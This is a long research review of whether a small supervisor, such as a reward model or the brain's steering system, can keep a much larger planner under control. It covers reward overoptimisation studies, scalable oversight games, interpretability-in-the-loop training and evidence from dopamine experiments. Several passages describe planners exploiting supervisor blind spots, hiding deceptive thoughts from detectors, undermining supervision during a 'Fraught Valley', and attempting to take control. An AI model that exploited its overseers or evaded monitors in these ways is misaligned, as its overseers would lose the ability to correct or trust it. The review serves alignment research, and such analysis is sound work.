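Avoiding an experience takes so little knowledge that a weak planner can do it about as well as a strong one. The hypothesis predicts that a stronger planner will be better at false signals and concealment. A supervisor that doesn't learn keeps making the same errors. A stronger planner considers more plans, so it finds more that the supervisor overrates, and the reward makes it likely to repeat them. This applies Garrabrant's point about relative scale to a module that gives rewards.

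### More plans, more errors

The harm this does depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Suppose the real quality of plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The supervisor's score for each plan is its real quality plus a random error, and the planner adopts the plan with the highest score. On average, the planner gets the following:

| Plans considered | Standard deviation of the errors | Real quality of the chosen plan | Amount by which the supervisor overrates it |
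|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The wider search doubles the overrating, as predicted, but it also doubles the real quality of the plan. The bottom row shows that the supervisor can keep up by becoming modestly more accurate. When the planner considers a hundred times as many plans, the overrating stays at 1.1 if the supervisor's errors are a little over a third smaller.

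The result is very different if a few plans fool the supervisor completely. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the highest possible score. A planner that considers ten plans will come across such a plan in about 0.1 per cent of searches. With 1,000 plans, that rises to nearly 10 per cent, and with 100,000 it happens almost every time. Reducing the supervisor's ordinary errors doesn't help unless it also corrects the scores of these plans.

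The argument from relative scale is therefore strong if the supervisor has rare but severe blind spots, but weak if its errors are small and random. Byrnes's supervisor probably has such blind spots, because its inborn rules test for patterns that many different situations can produce.

MIRI's sequence doesn't rule out designs that lack robustness to scale, but says their designers need a strong reason to think they are at the right scale. One reviewer of Garrabrant's post was ambivalent about relative scale in particular, because people can often get strong empirical evidence about it. That is a fair reply if the planner doesn't change after testing, but it is less reassuring if the planner keeps learning.

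### Two networks in competition

MIRI's example of a failure of relative scale is the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another judges them. Training can fail if either network gets too strong, because there is no longer any training signal.

In the original design, the image-maker learns from how the judge's verdict changes when the image changes. The strength of this signal is proportional to *D*, the probability the judge gives to a fake being real. If *D* is 0.5, the image-maker has plenty to learn from, but if the judge is so good that *D* is 0.001, the signal is 500 times weaker. If the image-maker instead becomes much better than the judge, the judge may give every image the same probability, which also leaves the image-maker with nothing to learn from.

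A planner in that position would keep whatever goals it had, since nothing it did would change its reward. That resembles the value lock-in Byrnes feared. But a planner that exploits its supervisor usually keeps learning, because it still gets a strong signal, and that signal strengthens the wrong plans.

The two cases also differ in what counts as success. The network's designers wanted images that nobody could tell from photographs, but a plan that the supervisor can't tell from a good one may still be bad. The image-maker also succeeds only when the judge makes a mistake, while a planner can often earn its reward without deceiving the supervisor.

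The judge also learns from each new fake and has a steady supply of real photographs for comparison, so it can correct a weakness that the image-maker has found. Byrnes's assessors can correct their weaknesses this way where they receive ground truth, but the supervisor's inborn rules can't. So the comparison is little help in estimating how far ahead a planner has to be before supervision fails.

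### What has to grow

A planner can be stronger in several ways, with different effects. One is absolute capability. A planner can't deliberately work around its supervisor until it understands that it has one, so a planner too weak to understand this may be harmless no matter how simple its supervisor is.

The planner's capability relative to the supervisor's matters most when more skill can still improve the result. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one is far more capable at other things. If a supervisor's job were that simple, a planner could keep growing without gaining any advantage over it.

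The amount of information the supervisor receives about each plan also matters. With ten yes-or-no scores, it can tell apart at most 1,024 kinds of plan. If the planner can generate a million plans, nearly a thousand will share each combination of scores, on average. Twenty scores allow more than a million combinations, so ten extra assessors could in principle make up for about a thousandfold increase in the number of plans the planner can generate. In practice, the scores would distinguish fewer plans because many would overlap or contain errors.

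A planner also has a channel to the outside world, and narrowing that channel limits the damage it can do. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) is MIRI's discussion of badly matched parts. In the comments on its forum version, a machine-learning engineer who writes as nostalgebraist described a system that could only show users a subset of some items. He thought that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced it. David Manheim replied that the underlying problem doesn't depend on how clever the part is, because nobody can give it the full objective. Both can be right, since a part with the wrong objective does little harm if its actions are limited enough. But limiting its actions doesn't help when the planner's purpose is to act freely in the world.

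Finally, a capable planner may not search very hard for its supervisor's errors. Rohin Shah, another commenter, pointed out that when he writes a post, he aims to write a good one but doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as much as possible. He suggested that a part of an agent could pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. Such a planner might leave most of its supervisor's errors undiscovered even if it were far more capable than the supervisor.

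### Changing one side at a time

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the sizes of the two sides affect exploitation. A language model from the GPT-3 family stood in for the planner. A reward model, which is a network that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer, stood in for the supervisor.

Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers. In some experiments they used reinforcement learning,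 and in others they generated *n* answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. Random errors like those in the table of plans can't produce that fall, because with them real quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may give very long answers higher scores even when the extra length adds nothing.

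For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α reflects how much the model gains early on, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The score peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1, and its height there is β*d*.

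**A larger supervisor helped a great deal.** The researchers held the language model at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the reward model. They could treat α as constant across sizes, but β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A small fall in β makes a large difference. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.4 when *d* is 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.8 and shifts it to a *d* of 4.5, so the model can move much further before optimisation starts to lower the gold score.

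**A larger planner made little difference.** Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, testing each against reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger language model gave better answers at the start and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. They call this "contrary to intuition", since they might have expected the larger model to exploit the reward model substantially faster.

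This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that cheating gets easier as the planner grows. But it covers only two model sizes and compares them after the same amount of movement, so it doesn't show whether more capable systems will search harder. Gao and colleagues also say their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and warn that their formulas may break down once models can do that, which is the case the hypothesis is mainly about.

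### What later studies add

The evidence on planner size is still limited. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of work on how safety problems change with scale, lists the weak effect of planner size but notes that this finding rests on two sizes. However, it also reports that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards. In another case it lists, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

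That case involved direct alignment, in which developers train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A more capable planner may fall into crude exploits less often because it better understands what the examples have in common, but it might still use a subtle exploit that it understood.

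In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes on creative writing. Their supervisors were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that judged which of two stories was better. The models being trained had 0.6 to 8 billion. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit readers' votes on stories, rated the results on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means the higher-rated side should win about ten times out of eleven.

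Larger supervisors helped even when they were bigger than the model they trained. A writer with 4 billion parameters reached ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630 when trained with judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, averaged over the five best points in each run. Those judges gave only a verdict. Size helped less reliably when judges reasoned in words before deciding, and the judge with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

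With a 4-billion-parameter judge that only gave verdicts, larger writers reached higher ratings. With a reasoning judge of the same size, the largest writer reached the highest peak, but its ratings began to decline after about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the 460 steps. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger writers may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they don't claim to have shown it.

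This result looks more like the hypothesis than the earlier one does. Part of the difference may come from what each study measured, since Raychev and colleagues counted training steps while Gao and colleagues measured distance moved. But the larger model in the earlier experiment moved less far per step, so we can't assume that larger models move faster.

Raychev and colleagues also found that testing a supervisor in advance can be misleading. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories, yet the simple judges trained the better writer in seven of eight comparisons. In another test, a judge that was 79 per cent accurate trained a better writer than a later version that was 82 per cent accurate. A supervisor's accuracy on ordinary plans is a poor predictor of its accuracy on plans from a planner that has optimised against it.

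Even the highest-rated writer began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line in one setting. The 32-billion-parameter judge may also have had a weakness. When a different large model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with the simple judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

### Oversight across a gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made language models compete, which the two sides in Gao's experiment did not do. One model played an overseer and the other tried to get past it in one of four games, which included debates and attempts to hide harmful behaviour in computer code. The researchers rated each model separately in each role and compared these ratings with its general capability, measured by a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers.

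They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general capability were 400 Elo points above the first overseer's. The estimates were about 52 per cent for debate and between 9 and 14 per cent for the other three games. These figures already assume that intermediate models can help, and they fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

The fall supports the claim about relative scale more directly than anything in Gao's experiment, because here one side was trying to win. But the researchers instructed the models to work against the overseer, so the games measure what a model can do, not whether it would try. The large difference between debate and the other games also shows that the outcome doesn't depend only on the size of the gap. A well-chosen task can give the overseer an advantage that makes up for much of the gap.

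### Could the supervisor be an AI too?

If a fixed supervisor falls behind, designers could help it. When Byrnes conceded the point about relative scale in 2020, he added that the supervisor doesn't have to be simple. Less powerful AIs could steer a more powerful one, perhaps by running faster, working in many copies, and using interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a network.

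The supervisor could also learn as the planner does. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of periodically replacing the reward model with a new one trained on fresh judgements. Doing this *k* times over the same distance adds β*d* log *k* to the formula. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, a model that moves a distance of 10 against one reward model ends at −1.5, worse than where it started. With four reward models used in turn, it ends at 5.4. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good on the new answers as the first was on the old ones, which would not hold if the planner's answers became too subtle for anyone to judge.

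Making use of more optimisation also requires many more fresh judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a limit on how much a system can improve from *M* comparisons and an amount of optimisation *K*. The improvement grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, *K* or log *M*. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation doesn't help without more comparisons. Because of the logarithm, developers must multiply the number of comparisons by the same factor for each equal step up in useful optimisation.

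An AI that supervises a stronger AI also needs supervision. One way to provide it is a chain in which people check a weak AI, that AI checks a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply. The table applies the standard Elo formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that general capability helps both sides equally.

| Steps in the chain | Success if the task favours neither side | Success if the task favours the overseer by 400 points |
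|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

A chain helps only if the task already favours the overseer, and even then too many steps make oversight worse. None of these figures would be acceptable for a dangerous system.

By 2026 Byrnes had become much less hopeful about this remedy. A brain-like AI might have ten thoughts a second at human speed, and he expects such AIs to run 10 to 100 times faster. If a person needed a minute to judge each thought, it would take 600 people to keep up with one AI at human speed and 60,000 at a hundred times that speed. Byrnes doubts that an equally capable AI could follow another's thoughts in real time, even if it ran a thousand times faster, because a mind that learns from scratch invents its own concepts.

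He also argues that a tower of AIs needs a safe one at the bottom, and that if we had a safe AI, we would do better to use it directly. In the discussion of *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, someone replied that the bottom of the tower could be a human who isn't scheming, with each trusted assistant helping to oversee the next. Byrnes agreed that this answered what he had written and revised the passage, but still rejects the approach for other reasons.

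His objection about speed is strongest if the supervisor has to judge every thought. A supervisor that checked only the plans about to lead to important actions would have far less to read, but the planner might then do its dangerous thinking in the thoughts that go unchecked.

A very capable supervisor could also cause problems. When asked how an agent's belief-forming part could be too strong, Garrabrant described one whose goal is to have accurate beliefs. It might briefly distort those beliefs to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control, then use that control to make the world more predictable, for instance by destroying anything surprising. He called this pretty unrealistic and doesn't think anyone would build such a part on purpose. Still, if developers replace a simple supervisor with a clever one, they have to get the goals of two capable systems right.

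### The Fraught Valley

Byrnes's other hope in 2020 was to make the planner corrigible before it could undermine its supervisor. This relies on the idea that a roughly corrigible planner would want its designers to find and correct its remaining faults, so they wouldn't have to get everything right on the first attempt.

*Reward Is Not Enough* names the stages before and after what Byrnes later called a "terrifying handoff". The planner starts on the Path of Incompetence, where it can't yet undermine its supervision. If all goes well, it reaches the Trail of Corrigibility, where it understands how the supervision works and approves of it. Any gap between the two is the Fraught Valley, where the planner can undermine its supervision and doesn't yet endorse it.

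Suppose a planner becomes able to corrupt its supervisor after six months of training and comes to endorse supervision after nine. The Valley, the period between these two points, then lasts three months. Designers can shorten it by making it start later or end sooner. For example, making the supervisor and its interpretability tools harder to corrupt might delay the start to month seven or eight. Byrnes values every obstacle that delays the danger, even if none would stop a superintelligence.

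They can also try to install good motives sooner. Byrnes suggests directing the planner's attention so that it learns the concepts needed for corrigibility early and learns about itself late. But as with paperclips, nobody can attach a motive to these concepts until the planner has formed them, so he is interested in writing some parts of the world-model by hand. He calls the whole business a "terrifying awful mess", though he says success doesn't seem impossible.

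The Valley makes the hypothesis more precise by shifting the focus from the planner's strength to the order in which it acquires its abilities and motives. A very capable planner that became corrigible in time would be safer than a weaker one still in the Valley. But nobody has measured when either change happens in a planner of this kind, and there may be no clear moment for either. A planner might be able to deceive one assessor long before it could disable the whole supervisor.

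The planner might also leave the Valley and later return to it. This was Byrnes's main doubt in 2020. A planner's goals depend on its concepts, which change as it learns and reflects. Suppose a planner wants to do what its operator wishes, then discovers that the operator's answers depend on how it words the question. It now has to decide which answers reflect the operator's real wishes, and its original goal doesn't settle that. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. Byrnes called it his usual example of a safety problem that might have no solution.

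He compares an AI that keeps learning to a new president who sincerely wants to resist corruption. The president can ask an honest accountant to watch their bank accounts and can meet regularly with a trusted friend, but has no reliable way to decide what they will want in a few years.

A commenter on Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) proposed another way to keep a growing planner cooperative, which is to make it risk-averse and pay it. Suppose it values *w* resources at 1 − e^(−*w*), so that no amount is worth more than 1. If an attempt to take control would succeed with probability *p* and otherwise leave it with nothing, the attempt is worth at most *p*. A guaranteed payment of about 2.3 is enough to outweigh a 90 per cent chance of success, rising to about 4.6 for a 99 per cent chance and 6.9 for 99.9 per cent.

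On these figures, the payment needed for cooperation rises slowly as the planner gets stronger, although no payment is enough once success is certain. The commenter is much too confident that this attitude to risk is easy to train and impossible to game. The calculation applies only to a planner that has acquired the attitude, and the difficulty is that rewards may produce a different motive from the intended one.

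### One reward or several?

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes also proposes changing the rewards. He imagines an AI trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network thinks up designs, and another chooses what to say to the people in charge. If a single reward trains both parts and makes the AI a little too keen on solar panels, the AI may choose its words partly to manipulate people into letting it continue.

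Byrnes would therefore give the part that chooses words a separate reward for clear and honest communication, one that doesn't depend on solar panels. This is similar to the songbird's separate rewards for singing and practising. He says he has no specific plan, but he would be surprised if the safest possible design used the same reward for making plans and for talking to people.

This seems to go against MIRI's advice to "aim to have a unified system" that doesn't work against itself. In its sequence, MIRI warns that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them unless there is a strong explanation of why it always can. If one part's goal is to speak honestly and another's is to build solar panels, they could end up trying to outsmart each other.

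Byrnes replies that a system can be stable even if its parts have different goals. He would enjoy having a copy of AlphaZero, and it wouldn't bother him that its goal is to win at chess rather than to bring about world peace. He also wouldn't want his eyesight to serve his desires, because he would rather see what is there. He adds that AlphaZero's different goal is acceptable because AlphaZero is limited. If it were an arbitrarily powerful agent pursuing its own goals, he would want it to share his.

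Both sides accept that parts with different goals are dangerous when they are powerful, and Byrnes agrees that the parts of an agent may start trying to trick or hack one another. They disagree mainly about whether an honest speaker can stay limited. To describe a new solar panel accurately, the speaker has to understand the design, and to reveal a hidden purpose it has to understand the planner's motives. If it learns about these only from the planner, the planner can mislead it into honestly repeating something false.

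Separate rewards remove one motive for manipulation, but the supervisor still has to understand what the planner tells it. A person or system must also decide which statements are honest, and a judge that can't understand the planner's work may reward explanations that merely sound clear.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes has recently asked whether a better reward could reduce the supervisor's need to keep up with the planner. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change in the reward can completely change the result. AlphaZero, for example, would become superb at losing if it received +1 for losing and −1 for winning, with the rest of the program unchanged.

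He places most of his hope in rewards that respond to thoughts as well as behaviour. *Reward Function Design* explains why it matters which part of the system generalises. Suppose you see a large spider and then close your eyes. The spider is still there, but the supervisor's detector no longer fires. If only the value function generalises from seeing a spider to knowing that one is nearby, the fear won't last, because you will learn that no penalty follows when your eyes are closed. Closing them will start to seem like a good solution.

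The result is different if an assessor generalises before the supervisor computes the reward. Thinking of the spider then produces a real penalty every time, even with your eyes closed, so the value function has nothing to unlearn. In the same way, an AI might receive a penalty for the thought of deceiving someone, whether or not anyone would find out.

The standard objection is that this trains the planner to hide its thoughts. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such a detector "The Most Forbidden Technique", because developers lose their means of finding out what the AI is doing. Byrnes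 thinks both are completely right about the straightforward version of this training in language models.

He argues that a brain-like design can avoid the most obvious form of the problem by keeping beliefs separate from desires, which also guards against wishful thinking. If the detector reads the beliefs and the reward changes only the desires, training doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form the detector can't read.

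Byrnes added a correction a week after publishing the essay. Suppose the belief part already contains two plans for deceiving someone, and only one of them sets off the detector. Reward will strengthen the other plan if the planner happens to try it. Training won't create an undetectable plan directly, but it may lead the planner towards one by rewarding intermediate plans.

Readers doubted that anyone could apply the idea to current networks, which don't separate beliefs from desires. One reader suggested gradient routing, a technique that limits which parameters each kind of training can change. He acknowledged that it isn't clear whether a network has parameters that hold only desires, or how to create them without making the system less capable.

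Even with a clean separation, the planner's size would matter. A planner that considers few plans might never produce one that the detector misses. A planner that considers a hundred times as many has many more chances to produce one, and the reward would begin strengthening that plan the first time it got past the detector.

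## What does the human brain show?

If Byrnes's division of the brain is right, the brain is the nearest thing to a working example of a small supervisor guiding a much larger planner. In 2025 a commenter asked him how the steering part, which makes up about 10 per cent of the human brain, can act as critic for the learning part, which makes up about 90 per cent. This arrangement is surprising if supervision needs the two parts to be evenly matched.

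Byrnes replied by asking what it would look like if the human brainstem failed to supervise something much smarter than itself. This is a good question because people who agree on the facts about human behaviour can still disagree about which of them count as failures of supervision.

### Ninety to ten

The telencephalon's share of brain volume differs greatly between species. Byrnes compares these shares in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introductory series. The telencephalon mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, which he assigns to the planner. The last column divides the telencephalon's share by that of the rest of the brain.

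| Animal | Telencephalon's share of the brain | Ratio to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 6.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 79% | 3.8 |
| Some parrots | 77% | 3.3 |
| Chicken | 51% | 1.0 |
| Crocodile | 45% | 0.8 |
| Frog | 22% | 0.3 |

The human ratio is about 24 times the frog's. If supervisors lost control as soon as planners outgrew them by a modest factor, parrots should neglect food and danger more often than chickens do, but nobody in this debate has pointed to such a pattern.

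Volume is only a rough guide to capability. The telencephalon figures leave out the cerebellum, which Byrnes counts as part of the planner. The 90 per cent figure, however, overstates the mismatch because it includes the assessors, which serve the supervisor. According to Asterisk, Byrnes expects most of the assessors to be in the extended striatum, which is on the learning side.

### How the small part might manage

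The commenter suggested that the supervisor uses the planner's understanding through the assessors. Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at DeepMind, gave an example of how far this could extend in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He would feel ashamed if he described the AI researcher Yann LeCun's theory badly on the show, although neither LeCun nor podcasts existed when the human brain evolved. An assessor for shame could still respond, much as the one for spiders responds to a spoken warning.

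This would explain why the supervisor doesn't have to grow as fast as the planner. The assessors can use each concept the planner learns, so they can cover more as it learns more. But the ground truth that corrects them still comes from the same inborn circuits, which can't detect whether LeCun is really annoyed.

The supervisor also has its own senses and control over the body. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away, so a mouse can flee without its planner recognizing the danger or choosing to run. Similarly, you can decide to hold your breath, but you can't keep it up for long. This makes the supervisor hard to defeat in matters of immediate survival, but it doesn't help with long-term decisions, such as those about a pension.

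Another possibility is that the supervisor is small but very elaborate. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that sort mouse brain cells into thousands of types. The greatest variety is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have more neurons. Chen and Macosko argue that the planner grows by repeating the same modules, while the supervisor grows by adding new kinds of cell for particular jobs. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in order while tracking breathing.

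They describe both patterns as power laws, in which the number of cell types rises as the number of neurons raised to an exponent that is below 1 for the planner and above 1 for the supervisor. If the exponents were 0.3 and 1.2, for example, a region with a hundred times as many neurons would have about 4 times as many cell types if it belonged to the planner, and about 250 times as many if it belonged to the supervisor.

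This may also explain why the supervisor didn't grow enough to keep the ratio constant, which had struck the commenter, who wondered whether the size of the genome prevented it. Chen and Macosko argue that a bigger cortex needs little extra genetic information because it mostly repeats an existing template. They point out that the human line's cortex doubled in size compared with the chimpanzee's in only 6 million years. A bigger supervisor, though, would need new instructions for each new circuit.

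The cell counts are good evidence that the two parts are built differently. They are weaker evidence about control, because a circuit can be intricate and still be easy to fool. They also come from mice, so they can't show whether the supervising part of the human brain became more elaborate as the cortex expanded. The interpretation is also not independent of Byrnes, whom Chen and Macosko thank for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing.

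Time may also have mattered. The commenter guessed that the ratio took many millions of years to move from about 50:50 to 90:10, and that evolution fixed the faults during that time, or perhaps hasn't finished fixing them. At 25 years to a generation, 6 million years is 240,000 generations. In each one, people would have left fewer descendants if their planners had escaped in ways that stopped them from eating or having children.

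But this process tolerates many individual failures. A fault that ruined one life in a thousand would barely slow a population's growth, yet among 8 billion people it would ruin 8 million lives. An AI developer has far fewer generations to work with and may not be able to tolerate even one failure.

### Many drives instead of one

A varied supervisor might also be harder to exploit than a simple one. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) treat each human goal as an imperfect stand-in, or proxy, for evolutionary fitness. The hypothalamus contains separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating, and the planner learns many more. The researchers argue that these goals track fitness better when they balance one another than when a person pursues one to excess. They describe addiction and rumination as getting stuck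 on a single goal.

This could limit the damage from false signals. Suppose the first meal of the day earns a reward of 8 and each further meal earns half as much as the one before. A planner that found a way to fake meals could collect 8 + 4 + 2 + …, which never exceeds 16 in a day. The third fake meal would still earn 2, but the planner would do better to get a drink or some sleep for 8.

The protection fails if the planner can reach a signal that all the drives share. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) altered mice so that laser light would activate their dopamine neurons, and gave them a lever that turned on the laser. The mice readily learned to press it. Unlike pressing for food, pressing for the laser did not decline as the mice became satiated; in terms of the example, every press kept giving 8.

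It also matters which part of the brain balances the competing drives. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe the striatum as a "parliament" that selects between competing goals, whereas Chen and Macosko assign that role to the steering part. If the striatum does it, the planner's side of the brain has some influence over which drive wins. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues didn't test their proposal in their short commentary, so it remains a plausible but undemonstrated defence.

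### Can the learner set off its own reward?

The mice with the lever show that an animal will work for the dopamine signal alone if it can trigger that signal, and some animals will even endure pain for it. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* describes an experiment in which mice poked their noses into a hole to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and every third stimulation came with an electric shock to the feet. Some mice soon cut back, while others carried on despite the shocks.

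In both experiments, researchers provided the means of changing the signal. The hypothesis requires a planner that can change the signal by thinking, and two lines of research come closer to testing that.

In *Cognitive Neurostimulation* (2016), MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues studied whether people can voluntarily activate the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small region deep in the brain and a major source of dopamine. According to Duke Today's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016), participants lay in a scanner and tried to motivate themselves for 20 seconds at a time in whatever way they liked. At first they couldn't raise VTA activity consistently.

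The researchers then divided them into four groups. The first group watched an on-screen thermometer that rose and fell with their own VTA activity. The second got feedback from a different brain region, the third got fake feedback, and the fourth saw only a visual distraction. The first group learned to raise their VTA activity and could still do so after the thermometer was removed. Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center* adds that some people in the comparison groups also raised theirs. Its writer, a colleague of the researchers, took part and got little response from thinking about winning a million dollars but a large one from imagining a race in front of a cheering crowd.

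MacInnes suggested to the writer that VTA activity might not produce a clear feeling. If so, people may have been unable to raise the activity at first because they couldn't tell when they were succeeding, and the thermometer gave them that information. This is worrying for the hypothesis, because a more capable planner might find a way to get such information for itself.

Later work makes the result less certain. Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, combined two other studies, totalling 59 people. They measured how much each person's ability to raise midbrain activity without feedback improved from before training to after. The 42 people who had seen accurate feedback improved no more on average than the 17 who had seen it upside down, and the average improvement in both groups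 was close to zero. Individuals varied widely. Among those who had seen accurate feedback, people who improved more during training tended to keep more control afterwards, with a correlation of 0.62.

It is also uncertain whether people can raise this activity before they receive any feedback. Both groups could do so in *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, one of the two studies that Hellrung and colleagues reused, but MacInnes's participants could not.

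None of this shows that people can reward themselves by thought. The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, and MacInnes told NPR (2016) that more experiments were needed to establish whether the activity releases dopamine. His colleague Alison Adcock said that any chemical effect was certainly smaller than that of a drug like Adderall. They hadn't tested whether the training changed anyone's behaviour.

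**Mice were rewarded for releasing dopamine.** In *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021) measured dopamine directly. They implanted cells in the part of the mouse cortex that handles touch, and these cells change colour when dopamine is present. Even with nothing to respond to, the mice had a burst of dopamine about once every 140 seconds.

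The researchers then gave nine mice a drop of sugar water whenever their dopamine rose above a threshold. The threshold went up after each success and fell gradually when the mouse wasn't succeeding. The sugar water was the only feedback the mice received. The first hour-long session had no clear effect, but their dopamine rose during the second.

| | Before training | Second day of training | Next day, without sugar water |
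|---|---|---|---|
| Background dopamine level | Flat | Rising | Flat |
| Average length of a burst | 12 seconds | 43 seconds | Significantly shorter than in training |
| Average start of a burst, compared with licking | 11 seconds after | 5 seconds before | 23 seconds after |

The timing for the second day excludes one outlier, but the change from before training is still significant with it included. When three of the mice got sugar water again, their dopamine rose again. Three other mice that got sugar water at random times showed no such rise, so the sugar itself doesn't explain it.

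This is better evidence than the scans that an animal can learn to control its own dopamine. But the mice raised their dopamine to get sugar water, and they stopped when they no longer got it. If the extra dopamine had been rewarding in itself, they would have had a reason to continue. In this experiment, raising dopamine was more a way to get a reward than a reward itself.

That doesn't rule out self-reward elsewhere in the brain. Foo and colleagues measured dopamine in a sensory area, where the bursts didn't behave like reward prediction errors. One of the researchers wrote in Medical Xpress (2021) that they still had to connect the findings with the parts of the brain known to signal with dopamine, and to find out how the bursts affect behaviour such as foraging. Foo and colleagues speculate that the bursts might act as a false reward prediction error that sends an animal looking for food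 when no cue suggests there is any. Such an error could be useful, and it would come from random brain activity, not from a planner cheating.

Dopamine also shapes behaviour when nobody offers a reward. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* describes mice wandering freely in an open space. Dopamine in their striatum rose and fell as they moved, and the mice tended to repeat the movements that went with higher dopamine. They combined movements as if to maximise it. This could be the supervisor encouraging exploration or the planner finding movements that happen to raise dopamine, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

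These experiments make it plausible that the learning part can influence the dopamine system, and that training can strengthen this influence. They provide no example of an animal that produced reward by thought alone and preferred it to real rewards.

### Reassurance

Marblestone finds the brain encouraging. In his essay for Asterisk, he argues that the assessors, and the rules by which the supervisor uses them, are "how the brain aligns itself". They keep a growing network of learned motives in line with inborn demands. If researchers understood how this process produces the wish to help other people, they might design rewards that produce the same wish in an AI. He also mentions that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has become more hopeful because a baby can strongly influence its far more intelligent and powerful mother.

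A lot of evidence supports this view. Most people eat when they are hungry, avoid cliffs and care about their children, even though their planning modules are capable of calculus. Imagining a meal doesn't seem to satisfy anyone's hunger. People also feel shame, pride and affection about things that didn't exist when the inborn rules evolved.

But the mother responds to the baby because her supervisor already contains rules that make her care. Byrnes notes in *Two subsystems* that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world perfectly well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. A supervisor can therefore guide a planner effectively without making it kind. Byrnes expects AI developers to leave out the human social instincts by default, partly because nobody yet knows exactly how they work. Even if the brain proved that small supervisors can control large planners, the result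 would still depend on the supervisor's rules.

### Warning

People who see the human brain as a warning about AI cite drugs, contraception and deliberate self-denial. These failures differ in kind and in how strongly they support the hypothesis.

Addictive drugs are the closest human parallel to a planning module deceiving its supervisor. They act on the brain's reward machinery and produce the reward signal without the food, safety or company it evolved to encourage. A drug user doesn't have to understand any of this, so drug use needn't involve deception.

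Processed sugar is a milder case. Chen and Macosko list it with social media and sedentary entertainment as things that exploit drives that evolved in an earlier environment. But an inborn rule can become outdated even without a clever planner to exploit it. Their example is caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the migration no longer matches the plants' growth.

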